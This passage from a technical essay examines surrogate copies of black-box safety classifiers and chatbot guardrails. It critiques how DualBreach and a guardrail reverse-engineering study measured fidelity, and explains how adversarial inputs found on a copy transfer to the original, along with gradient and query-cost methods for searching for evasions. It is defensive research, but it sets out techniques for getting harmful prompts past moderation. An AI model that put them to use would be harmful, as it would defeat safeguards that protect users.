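A surrogate's error changes a decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. If the surrogate's scores are always within 0.05 of the target's, the two models can disagree only about inputs that the target scores within 0.05 of the threshold. Suppose 20 of the forum's 1,000 posts fall in this band. The surrogate then agrees with the target on at least 98% of posts. If its decisions on those 20 are no better than chance, overall agreement will be about 99%.

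An outsider who wants to know how small a change gets a blocked post through needs the surrogate to be accurate near the target's threshold. Agreement there is easy to report if the target returns scores. If it returns only labels, the evaluator can't tell which inputs are borderline for the target. The evaluator can select inputs by the surrogate's scores instead, but this leaves out those on which the surrogate is confidently wrong.

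Ordinary test inputs tend to lie far from the boundary. In the clothing experiment, Jagielski and colleagues noticed that the images copies agreed on most easily were also the most typical of their class.

### *DualBreach* and its two sets of proxies

*DualBreach* provides a rare measurement of proxies for commercial safety classifiers. It tested three proxies of OpenAI's moderation service and three of Google's. For each service, one proxy was trained on the full query set and two on distilled sets up to 96% smaller. The paper reports a TVD for each proxy. It also reports how many of 100 harmful prompts from each of three public test sets got past the real service and past each proxy. A prompt counted as passed if its score was 0.5 or lower. The figures below are for the prompts in their original form.

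| Model | TVD | AdvBench | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's service | – | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Proxy, full set | 0.0045 | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| Proxy, distilled set A | 0.0088 | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Proxy, distilled set B | 0.0125 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Google's service | – | 30% | 46% | 47% |
| Proxy, full set | 0.0584 | 55% | 66% | 44% |
| Proxy, distilled set A | 0.0397 | 55% | 69% | 72% |
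| Proxy, distilled set B | 0.0678 | 61% | 70% | 73% |

The paper takes the OpenAI proxies' low TVDs as a sign that they are very similar to the original, and the Google proxies' higher TVDs as a sign of weaker similarity. It still concludes that both sets of proxies "effectively simulate" the real services. But it doesn't define TVD, identify the test inputs, or explain how it combined the 11 categories that OpenAI's service scored at the time or the 16 that Google's scored. The appendix has a heading for metrics with nothing under it.

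The published numbers rule out the most natural reading, which is that the TVD compares the distributions of the deciding scores on these test prompts. As explained above, two models' pass rates can't differ by more than the TVD between their scores. At a TVD of 0.0088, the largest possible gap is 0.88 points, but that proxy's pass rate on AdvBench was 10 points below OpenAI's. Pooling all 300 prompts doesn't remove the conflict, because the gap in overall pass rates is larger than the reported TVD for all six proxies. (The bands could have been so wide that 0.5 fell inside one of them, but then the TVD would say little about decisions.)

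The paper might have computed TVD on other inputs, or averaged it over inputs or categories. Averaging over categories could make almost any proxy look good. For example, if the real service gives a prompt 0.56 in one of 11 categories and 0 in the other ten, and the proxy gives it 0.45 and ten zeros, the average difference per category is 0.01. That is within the range reported for the OpenAI proxies, yet the real service flags the prompt and the proxy passes it. The proxies also score each category independently, so a prompt's scores needn't add up to 1 and aren't a probability distribution. And if the test inputs resembled the training data, they probably included a lot of ordinary text, since four of the five training data sets consist of general questions or reviews. Two models that score such text near 0 will almost inevitably have a small TVD.

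TVD was also a poor guide to which proxy had the closest pass rates. Among the Google proxies, the one with the lowest TVD missed the real pass rates by 23 to 25 points on all three test sets. The proxy trained on the full set had a higher TVD, but its gaps were 25, 20 and 3 points. Among the OpenAI proxies, the one with the second-lowest TVD had an average gap of 7.7 points, compared with 5 points for the one with the third-lowest.

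OpenAI's service passed 86% to 99% of the prompts, so a model that never flags anything would have gaps of only 6, 14 and 1 points. Its average gap, 7 points, is smaller than that of the proxy trained on distilled set A. On two of the three test sets, the proxy trained on distilled set B also flagged nothing, passing all 100 prompts. Only the proxy trained on the full set, with an average gap of 2.3 points, looks clearly better than no classifier.

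The real service flagged only 21 of the 300 prompts, and the pass rates don't show whether any proxy flagged the same ones. On HarmBench, for example, the service flagged one prompt and the full-set proxy flagged six. The two agree on 95% of the prompts if the proxy's six include the service's one, and on 93% if they don't, so even the agreement rate would barely change if the proxy missed the only prompt the service flagged.

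The high pass rates may be partly due to the service's policy. Its 11 categories all concerned hate, harassment, sex, violence or self-harm, and a classifier with no category for fraud or hacking will probably pass requests for help with either.

Google's service is a harder test because it flagged more than half of the prompts on every set. The proxies for it were mostly too lenient. On AdvBench, the full-set proxy passed 55 prompts and the real service passed 30, so Google would have stopped at least 25 of the prompts that the proxy passed. *DualBreach* treats a gap of up to 20 points as acceptable variation. Seven of the nine gaps on original prompts exceed that limit, but all nine are within it on prompts that the attack had rewritten.

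The paper suggests that the gaps arose because Google's service sets no definite threshold, so the experimenters chose 0.5. That may be part of the explanation, because small errors in the proxy's scores will flip many decisions if many prompts score close to 0.5. But the experimenters applied the same threshold to the proxy and the service, so a proxy that reproduced Google's scores exactly would have matched the service's pass rate at any threshold.

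Even a small gap in pass rates wouldn't show that a proxy is faithful. The full-set Google proxy came within 3 points of the real service on HarmBench, passing 44 prompts to the service's 47, but with those totals the two could agree on anywhere from 9% to 97% of prompts. The real service passed 41% of the 300 prompts overall. A model that ignored the text and passed prompts at random at that rate would have expected gaps of 11, 5 and 6 points, closer on average than any of the three proxies. These results don't establish how faithful the Google proxies were, and for the OpenAI proxies they show mainly that a permissive classifier is easy to resemble.

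### The guardrail reverse-engineering study

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports copying the guardrails of three commercial chatbots, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, with a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 and less than $85 in query charges. The surrogate is a small open language model that writes answers, trained on the finished chatbots' responses. The paper's definition of a guardrail includes safety rules built into the language model, so it makes sense to imitate the whole system. But the results don't show how well the surrogate copies a separate safety classifier, because, as described earlier, the language model's own refusals are mixed in with the classifier's.

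Yao and colleagues based the rule matching rate on a multiple-choice test of values, not on guardrail decisions. The test covered nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, and they measured how well the surrogate's choices matched the chatbot's. When the surrogate had trained on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety measures), accuracy was above 0.90 for all three chatbots, and F1 scores ranged from 0.930 for DeepSeek to 0.951 for ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that the surrogate captured deeper preferences that shape the chatbots' behavior, as well as their surface-level moderation.

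That is possible, but a chatbot's opinion on an ethical question is different from its decision to block a prompt. Separately developed chatbots probably also give the same answer to many such questions, since their makers train them to be agreeable on similar topics. Showing that the match came from copying would require the surrogate's score on the same test before it was trained on the chatbot's answers, which the main results don't include.

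In a second test, closer to what a guardrail does, the surrogate and the chatbots answered the same harmful prompts, and three other models rated the toxicity of the answers. The table gives the average ratings from two of these judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o, for the best version of the surrogate. The "injection" set contains prompts with planted instructions meant to take over the model.

| Chatbot and test set | Llama Guard: chatbot | Llama Guard: surrogate | GPT-4o: chatbot | GPT-4o: surrogate |
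| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, jailbreak | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek, jailbreak | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3, jailbreak | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT, injection | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| DeepSeek, injection | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3, injection | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.570 | 0.560 |

As Yao and colleagues stress, their surrogate did better than those built with two earlier extraction methods, which scored 0.254 to 0.317 on the first comparison in the table. But its answers were still eight times as toxic as ChatGPT's by that measure. Across all three judges, the surrogate had a higher toxicity score than ChatGPT in 15 of 18 comparisons.

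In the other three, all rated by GPT-4o on the injection set, the surrogate's answers were less toxic than the chatbot's. The study treats lower scores as better throughout. That would be right for someone building a safe chatbot, but any difference from the original's scores, even a safer one, makes the copy less exact. Like a low TVD, equal averages wouldn't show that the two systems had refused the same prompts.

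To track training, the study defines "learning progress" by comparing how far the chatbot and the surrogate are from an untrained base model's toxicity score:

LP = (chatbot − base) / (surrogate − base).

As printed, the formula gives 2 for a surrogate whose score is halfway between the base score and the chatbot's, and the value falls toward 1 as the surrogate improves. The reported values rise instead, from 0.73 after 120 training steps to 1.0 after 600 in the ChatGPT injection test, so Yao and colleagues may have used the inverse of the printed formula. Either way, a value of 1 means only that the average scores are equal. Yao and colleagues interpret the result as effective replication of ChatGPT's moderation strategy, but note that progress was more modest according to the other two judges.

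The study also measured how accurately the surrogate separates harmful from harmless prompts, with results between 0.84 and 0.90. The figures for ChatGPT's surrogate on the jailbreak set imply that it flagged 170 of 200 harmful prompts and 10 of 200 harmless ones, which is 90% accuracy. This is accuracy against the true labels, and the study doesn't present it as agreement with the chatbot. If ChatGPT's guardrail was also 90% accurate on those prompts, the surrogate and the guardrail could agree on anything from 80% to 100% of them.

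Yao and colleagues trained a surrogate on each type of attack and tested it on the other, which is a good model for other studies. Accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points compared with training and testing on the same type. The share of harmful prompts detected fell further in some cases. For example, ChatGPT's surrogate caught 85% of harmful prompts in the jailbreak set after training on jailbreaks, but 71.5% after training on injections. Yao and colleagues call this consistent transferability, which seems fair as a description of general skill at spotting harmful prompts, but it is not evidence that errors transfer from the surrogate to the chatbot.

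### Reporting fidelity

A sound fidelity report starts with the two models' answers to the same inputs. For decisions, the most informative summary is a table counting the inputs that both models flag, only the target flags, only the surrogate flags, and neither flags. Readers can compute agreement, kappa and both flag rates from these counts. Neither *DualBreach* nor the reverse-engineering study publishes such a table, although their experiments must have produced most of the data for one.

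Evaluators should break the counts down by policy category, with enough inputs in each. If a surrogate finds about 90% of the target's flags, an evaluator needs roughly 140 flagged inputs to estimate that share to within 5 points. At the forum's flag rate of 6%, that takes more than 2,300 randomly chosen posts. With only the 21 prompts that OpenAI's service flagged in the *DualBreach* test, the margin would be more than 10 points either way. An evaluator can save effort by deliberately including more flagged inputs, provided the report gives the rates for flagged and passed inputs separately.

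The same inputs should also be run through two baselines. A model that never flags anything shows how much agreement is due to the target rarely flagging anything. An ordinary classifier trained on public data shows how much is due to both models being right, which explained nearly all the agreement for the copy of Facebook's image classifier.

If the target returns scores, the report should give the average difference in score and the agreement rate within a stated distance of the threshold. For surrogates that explain individual predictions, *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends stating the size of the neighborhood the surrogate is meant to cover and the share of test cases it fits acceptably, and marking regions where an overall surrogate is unreliable. Averages over the whole test set can't replace these local measures, because a surrogate may fit well everywhere except in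 the region its owner cares about.

Studies also need to report fidelity at several query counts. On the house-number pictures, a copy trained only on the target's answers agreed with the target on 79.5% of test images after 250 queries, 89.9% after 1,000 and 94.7% after 4,000. With MixMatch, which also uses unlabelled images, the figures were 96.4%, 97.5% and 97.6%. The gap between the two methods was about 3 points at 4,000 queries but 17 at 250, and MixMatch had almost stopped improving by 1,000. A provider deciding how many queries to allow therefore needs the whole curve. Training steps, which the reverse-engineering study plots, can't substitute for query counts unless the report also gives the number of queries behind each step.

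Some of the test data should be unlike the data used to train the surrogate, partly because a surrogate can give the same answers as the target for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between predictions external fidelity, and notes that it doesn't guarantee that the surrogate reaches its decisions in the same way. Suppose the forum's classifier responds to insulting words, while the surrogate has learned to respond to exclamation marks. On a forum where people shout when they insult each other, the two will mostly agree. They will disagree on insults without exclamation marks, which an evaluator won't find by setting aside a random tenth of the original posts for testing. One check on internal fidelity, meaning whether the two models reach decisions in the same way, is to compare which input features affect each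 model's output most. With a closed target, this would take further queries with altered inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two neural networks, such as a surrogate and its target, always give the same answer is NP-hard. No known method does it efficiently in every case, even with access to the parameters of both. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to the inputs used to measure it, and should come with a description of them. For a live service, the report should also give the dates of the queries, because the provider may since have changed the model or its thresholds.

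## When errors found on a copy carry over to the original

An error transfers from one model to another when both misclassify the same input. A harmful text that gets past the surrogate is useful to an outsider only if it also gets past the target.

Most research on transfer uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a model misclassify them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) start with inputs that two models both classify correctly and alter them until the first model gets them wrong. The transfer rate is the share of these altered inputs that the second model also gets wrong.

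Testing only inputs that both models get right before alteration excludes errors the original would have made anyway. Suppose the forum's classifier passes 30 of 100 altered insults, but would have passed 10 of those 30 unaltered. The alterations caused 20 errors among the 90 it would have caught unaltered, so the transfer rate is 22%, not 30%.

### How a step on the copy moves the target

Suppose an input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Let **g** be the target's input gradient and **h** the surrogate's. Someone who wants to lower the score can see only **h**, so they take the step −ε**h**/|**h**|, which has length ε and points opposite to **h**.

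A small step changes the target's score by approximately the dot product of the step and **g**. The score therefore falls by

ε (**g** · **h**) / |**h**| = ε |**g**| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The fall is the product of the step length, the size of the target's gradient and the cosine of the angle. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

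*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this result for a model's loss instead of its score. For a classifier with one score, the loss gradient is a multiple of the score gradient, so the cosine is the same. The target's score can fall by at most ε|**g**|, and only when the two gradients point the same way. A step chosen on the surrogate achieves a fraction of that maximum equal to the cosine, which the paper calls gradient alignment. If the cosine is negative, the step that lowers the surrogate's score raises the target's.

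High alignment is unlikely to arise by chance when inputs have many features. Two unrelated directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in magnitude, which is 0.036 for an image of 784 pixels. An outsider can't compute the alignment directly, because that requires the target's gradient.

### A perfect match without transfer

Suppose the forum's classifier uses two numerical features, the amount of insulting language (*x*₁) and the number of exclamation marks (*x*₂). Its log-odds, leaving out the constant, are 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5, so a step of length 1 can change the log-odds by at most 5.

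Surrogate A has gradient (4, 3), and the target has gradient (3, 4). A unit step along A's gradient is (0.8, 0.6), which changes the target's log-odds by 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.96.

Surrogate B has gradient (4, −3). Suppose all the posts on the forum have seven units of insults for every unit of exclamation marks, so the data lie along the direction (7, 1). At (7, 1), the target gives 3 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 25 and B gives 4 × 7 − 3 × 1 = 25, and they match at every other point on the line too. But a unit step along B's gradient, (0.8, −0.6), changes the target's log-odds by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

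| Model | Gradient | Log-odds at (7, 1) | Change in the target after a unit step along this gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | (3, 4) | 25 | 5 |
| Surrogate A | (4, 3) | 31 | 4.8 |
| Surrogate B | (4, −3) | 25 | 0 |

Any fidelity measure that uses only the forum's posts will rank B above A, because A is off by 24% on every post. Yet A's errors transfer almost perfectly to the original, while a step along B's gradient achieves nothing.

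This can happen because the posts vary in only one direction. Any surrogate with gradient (3 + *k*, 4 − 7*k*) fits them exactly, and B has *k* = 1. A single query off the line would expose the difference, since a post with one exclamation mark and no insults gets 4 from the target and −3 from B. An outsider can easily find the missing direction when there are only two features, but a language model's input has thousands of dimensions, and ordinary text probably leaves many of them untested.

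### Early experiments on hosted classifiers

In the best-known early experiments, the copies were poor but their errors transferred well, the reverse of what happened with surrogate B. Papernot and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers through public services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google, copied them using only labels, and altered 10,000 test images to fool the copies. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The Amazon and Google results took 800 queries each. The companies hosted these models, but the researchers had supplied the training data, and none of the models moderated content.

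One copy of the MetaMind model started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn themselves. It classified only 67% of test images correctly, while the target was about 95% accurate, so the two could agree on at most about 72% of images. Yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the images altered to fool this copy. High fidelity on ordinary inputs is therefore not necessary for transfer, and surrogate B shows that it is not sufficient either.

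The alterations were large, though, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a related test on a model the researchers ran themselves, the misclassification rate was 85.22% when pixels could change by up to 0.5, but 22.35% when the limit was 0.25.

A more accurate surrogate seems to transfer better when the task and the method stay the same. In Papernot and colleagues' results for nine surrogates of a digit classifier, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and the target's misclassification rate from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation is still 0.81 without the one surrogate that had the same design as the target. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is "no strong correlation" between a surrogate's accuracy and transfer. They base this on three copies of a traffic-sign classifier, where the least accurate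 copy (60% correct, compared with 71% for the others) did about as well as the other two or better.

In the same paper, transfer almost vanished when the researchers trained the target on altered images as well as ordinary ones. Altered images that fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time fooled this target only 1.31% of the time. Larger alterations than those used in training fooled it 10.30% of the time.

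### Why models share weaknesses

One early explanation for why errors carry over is that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. In this view, described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that lowers one model's score tends to lower another's. Adversarial examples would then fill whole regions of the input space, so a step in that direction wouldn't have to land on a particular point.

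Tramèr and colleagues measured how large these regions are. A step that doesn't follow the gradient exactly can still cross the boundary if it is long enough. If a fifth of the maximum effect is enough, up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can work, because the squares of their cosines with the gradient can't add up to more than 1, and 25 × 0.2² = 1. The more such directions each model has, the more likely the two models are to share some.

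Researchers found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first of two simple networks trained on digits. Of these, 25 also fooled the second network, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. But for two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, the researchers found only 15 directions that fooled the first network, and about 2 of those also fooled the second.

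*PubDef* (2023) later also gave limited support. It examined 264 altered versions of each of three randomly chosen photographs and found some evidence that the alterations lay in a low-dimensional space when the models used to make them had been trained to resist such changes.

The 2017 study also compared the models' decision boundaries. In the direction of an adversarial example, a test image was on average 1.64 units from the surrogate's boundary, and the surrogate's and target's boundaries were 0.32 units apart. A step about 20% longer than needed to cross the surrogate's boundary would therefore typically cross both. The boundaries were also close in random directions and in the direction of a genuine image from another class. The models shared weaknesses because they had learned similar boundaries in general.

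An attacker can find some of these weaknesses without any surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s toward the average 7, and 7s toward the average 3, while keeping the digits readable. This reduced the accuracy of four types of model from at least 98% to between 39% and 76%. In Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments, the surrogates learned from separate images with ordinary labels, without any answers from the target. Attacks built on them transferred about as well when the surrogates had a fifth of the training data.

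A high transfer rate doesn't show that copying helped. Studies of surrogates, like studies of fidelity, need to compare the copy with a model trained on public data alone.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for why models share weaknesses. A classifier uses any pattern that predicts the right label, including patterns that people don't notice and that a small change can reverse. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so an alteration that exploits a shared pattern will fool both models.

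"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function *f* that turns an input into a number, with mean 0 and variance 1 across inputs. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input.

For example, suppose half the posts in a training set are insults (*y* = +1) and the rest are not (*y* = −1). Let *f* be +1 if a post doesn't end with a full stop and −1 if it does. If 70% of insults and 30% of other posts lack the full stop, the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the feature is useful. But anyone can add or remove full stops, which can bring the average down to −1. A classifier trained on these posts will probably still learn the pattern because it improves accuracy, and a second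 classifier trained on similar posts probably will too.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set whose labels looked wrong. They altered each photograph very slightly until an ordinary model put it in another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

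| Training data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of every training image pointed to a wrong answer. The alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary images.

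They then trained five network designs on the altered data. Designs that learned more from it were also more likely to be fooled by adversarial examples transferred from the original model. The sample is small and the comparison doesn't prove cause, but the result is what we would expect if the explanation is right.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that fragile features explain every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and can't be used to train a new model to classify ordinary images. There may also be no sharp line between fragile and meaningful features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the two are related, and that fragile features may be easier to interpret than the alterations make them look.

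Two accurate models can also rely on different fragile features. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case from images of 3s and 7s. On the original images, alterations transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then gave two central pixels values with opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel alone distinguishes a 3 from a 7, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. Both models remained easy to fool, but alterations made to fool one no longer fooled the other. The example is artificial, and it compares two types of model that learned from labelled data. A surrogate that could represent the pattern and was trained on the quadratic model's answers would presumably learn it too.

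### Three factors that affect transfer

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer. The first two, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's, appear in the formula above. The third is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input would vary if the surrogate were trained on a different sample of the same kind of data.

They tested all three on images of the digits 8 and 9, using ten random splits of the data. For each type of model, they compared a simpler version with a more complex one. Simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Simpler surrogates had more stable losses, and their errors transferred better. When a surrogate was more closely aligned with the target, attacks through it also tended to come closer to the success of attacks that used the target's own gradient.

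They repeated the tests on Android malware, which is closer to text because its features are discrete. Each app was represented as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requested a particular permission. They could add up to 30 features to each malicious app but not remove any, to avoid breaking it. The main findings held, but random forests, which combine many decision trees, were much harder to fool than they had been on digits, because changing a few features left many trees untouched, whereas changing every pixel slightly was likely to affect every tree.

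### What a search on a copy finds

Testing a surrogate on randomly chosen inputs shows its average error, but a search for low scores favours inputs where the surrogate's score is too low.

Suppose someone has 1,000 rewordings of an insulting post. The target's log-odds for them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's log-odds are the target's plus an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The rewording with the lowest surrogate score will be about 4.6 below average on the surrogate but only about 2.3 below average on the target, because half of the apparent improvement is the surrogate's error.

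If a post has to score 3 below average to pass, the surrogate predicts that the chosen post will pass easily, but the target will pass it only about one time in six. The surrogate's score greatly overstates the chance of success. Even so, a flawed surrogate can be useful, because a rewording picked at random would pass only about once in 740 tries.

Following gradients can make the problem worse, because a surrogate's scores can be almost exactly right while its gradients are badly wrong. The earlier classifier with one feature had log-odds of 3*x* − 2. Suppose a surrogate adds a tiny ripple:

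3*x* − 2 + 0.01 sin(1000*x*).

The two models' scores never differ by more than 0.01, so no ordinary fidelity test would detect a difference that matters. But the ripple's slope varies between −10 and 10, so the surrogate's slope varies between −7 and 13. The surrogate's slope has the wrong sign at about 40% of inputs, where a small step that lowers the surrogate's score raises the target's.

Demontis and colleagues found that smoother surrogates work better. On a surrogate with many ripples, a search can stop in a dip that the target doesn't have. They also found that adversarial examples transfer more often when the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' measurements of the distance between the two models' boundaries, since an input just past the surrogate's boundary may not be past the target's.

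Repeated steps can also move the search away from the data on which the surrogate learned to match the target. With surrogate B, the search leaves the line of real posts immediately, and all of the apparent progress comes from the surrogate's error. The low agreement on altered images in the clothing experiment showed that chance differences in training matter too.

### Why text is harder

The formula assumes that someone can change an input by any small amount in any direction. This suits images, where a pixel can become slightly darker, but not text, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "idiot" to "friend". A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and can compute a gradient for those numbers. Following the gradient usually leads to a point that doesn't match any real word, so a search has to choose from the available replacements.

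This choice weakens the link between alignment and transfer. Suppose only one of three possible one-word changes to a post is allowed. The table shows how each change affects each model's score.

| Change | Target | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 3 | +0.02 | 0 |

The cosine between the two columns is 0.52. If the changes could be made in any proportion, a step chosen using the surrogate would achieve 52% of the greatest possible effect on the target. But change 2 looks best on the surrogate, and it lowers the target's score by only 0.05, a sixth of what change 1 would have achieved. With other numbers, the same change could be best on both models, and choosing it using the surrogate would lose none of the effect. Average alignment is a weaker predictor of the outcome when a search can make only a few large changes.

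Models also differ in their tokenisers, which split text into tokens that can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. One model may treat an unusual spelling as a single token while another splits it into four. Their gradients then refer to different lists of numbers, so a cosine between them has no direct meaning. An evaluator can still compare the models by making the same edits to the text and recording how each score changes, as in the table. But a weakness that depends on how one tokeniser splits a word may not exist in a model with a different tokeniser.

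An altered text must also keep its harmful meaning, because a classifier that passes a post after a rewording has removed the insult has made no error. Small changes to pixels rarely turn a 3 into a 7, but adding or removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Counting reworded posts that are no longer insulting can greatly inflate a transfer rate. Suppose 100 reworded insults pass the surrogate and 60 of them also pass the target. Human reviewers find that 50 of the 100 are no longer insulting, and the target passed 45 of those. The surrogate therefore made 50 real errors and the target shared 15 of them, so the transfer rate is 30%, not 60%.

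Malware researchers face a similar problem, since an altered program has to keep working. Tramèr and colleagues fooled two malware classifiers by changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average, but they changed lists of features rather than working programs. They note that the average of all malicious apps, which guided the changes, probably doesn't describe a valid program.

### Transfer from parts of a language model

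In the more recent *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) study language models directly, but with much more access than an outsider would have. They hypothesise that in models that have learned to refuse harmful requests, one part works as a safety classifier that decides whether to refuse, and they try to approximate that part.

The researchers first examined the numbers that five models compute in each layer. Prompts that a model refused formed a separate cluster from those it answered, and the separation was greatest before the final layer. They suggest that later layers add information for other tasks, which partly obscures the distinction.

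Each surrogate combined a subset of a model's layers with a small classifier, trained on the output of those layers to predict whether the full model would refuse. The best surrogates reached an F1 score above 80% using as little as 20% of the model's architecture. Building one requires the model's parameters, so an attacker with access only to a closed classifier's public interface couldn't use this method. The surrogates also predict refusals by the language model itself, not by a separate guardrail.

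Attacks developed on a surrogate made from half of Meta's openly available Llama 2 succeeded against the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks developed on the full model directly. Demontis and colleagues mention other cases in earlier research in which a surrogate worked better, and explain that a search on a smoother surrogate can find errors that it would miss on the target. The Llama 2 surrogate also contained the target's own layers, so the two models' gradients were probably much more similar than those of a closed classifier and a separately built copy.

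### Limits from the commercial guardrail tests

The pass rates in *DualBreach* also put an upper bound on how often proxies' errors on unaltered prompts transferred to commercial classifiers. On AdvBench, the full-set proxy of Google's service made 55 errors, of which at most 30 (55%) transferred. For the proxy trained on distilled set B, the upper bound is 49%.

OpenAI's service passed so many of the same prompts that even a surrogate that flagged nothing would have a 94% transfer rate. The 2017 study's definition requires starting only with prompts that both models flag, which would leave at most six for the test.

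## What gradients add to the search for errors

Even if errors transfer, a surrogate is worth building only if it makes them easier to find. The usual argument is that its gradients do this. *DualBreach* makes that argument for commercial guardrails, but most of its success comes from rewording prompts without gradients, and the paper never measures what gradients from a trained copy add.

### The cost of a gradient

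Someone who can only query a classifier can estimate its gradient by finite differences. They get an input's score, increase one feature slightly, and see how much the score changes. For feature *i*, the estimate is

[*f*(**x** + δ**e**ᵢ) − *f*(**x**)] / δ,

where *f* is the score, δ is the size of the increase, and **e**ᵢ is a step of length 1 in that feature alone.

The forum classifier's log-odds are 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ plus a constant. For a post that scores 0.5, increasing *x*₁ by δ = 0.1 raises the score to 0.574, and increasing *x*₂ by the same amount raises it to 0.599. The estimated gradient is therefore (0.74, 0.99), close to the true gradient of (0.75, 1), and estimating it took three queries.

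With *d* features, the method takes *d* + 1 queries. BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers, so an estimate for one token would take 769. Images take far more queries. *Prior Convictions* (2018) counts 268,204 for Inception v3, a photo classifier with 268,203 input numbers. Measuring a step in both directions is usually more accurate but takes 2*d* queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives that number as 536,406 for images of the same size.

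The owner of a differentiable copy can instead use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the score back to the inputs and reuses the shared parts of the calculation. In the toy classifier, the score's slope with respect to the log-odds is *s*(1 − *s*) = 0.25. Multiplying this shared factor by the weights 3 and 4 gives both components of the gradient. In a large network, one backward pass computes all 768 components and takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a single score.

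A search that took 100 steps and estimated a new gradient at each would send the target 76,900 queries. The same search on a copy would send none. Training a copy like the smaller OpenAI proxies in *DualBreach* takes 1,100 queries, fewer than the direct search would send in its first two steps.

### Cheaper estimates

This comparison overstates the copy's advantage. It assumes that the copy's gradient is as good as the target's, and that the alternative is to estimate the target's full gradient.

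An outsider can get a rough estimate of the gradient by changing many features at once in a random direction, measuring how the score changes, and averaging over several directions. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) describes this as finite differences on a random basis, and reports that the distribution used to choose the directions matters little. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that one method of this kind reduced the queries needed to fool an image classifier by two to three orders of magnitude.

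The saving is possible because a search doesn't need the exact gradient. An estimate from *n* perpendicular random directions typically has a cosine of √(*n*/*d*) with the true gradient. This cosine, as explained earlier, is the fraction of the greatest possible effect that a small step achieves. The table gives the number of queries to the target that would produce a step as good as one from a copy with a given alignment, assuming 768 dimensions and a target that returns exact scores.

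| Copy's alignment with the target | Queries for an equally good step | Steps needed to repay 1,100 training queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 769 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 193 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 49 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 123 |

A well-aligned copy soon saves more queries than it took to build, but a poorly aligned one saves only a few per step. *DualBreach* reports no alignment figures for its proxies.

Outsiders can also combine a local copy's gradients with queries to the target. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) compares several ways of estimating a target's gradient, one of which uses the gradient of a local model. In that method, the local gradient gives a direction and queries to the target correct it, so a mediocre copy can still help.

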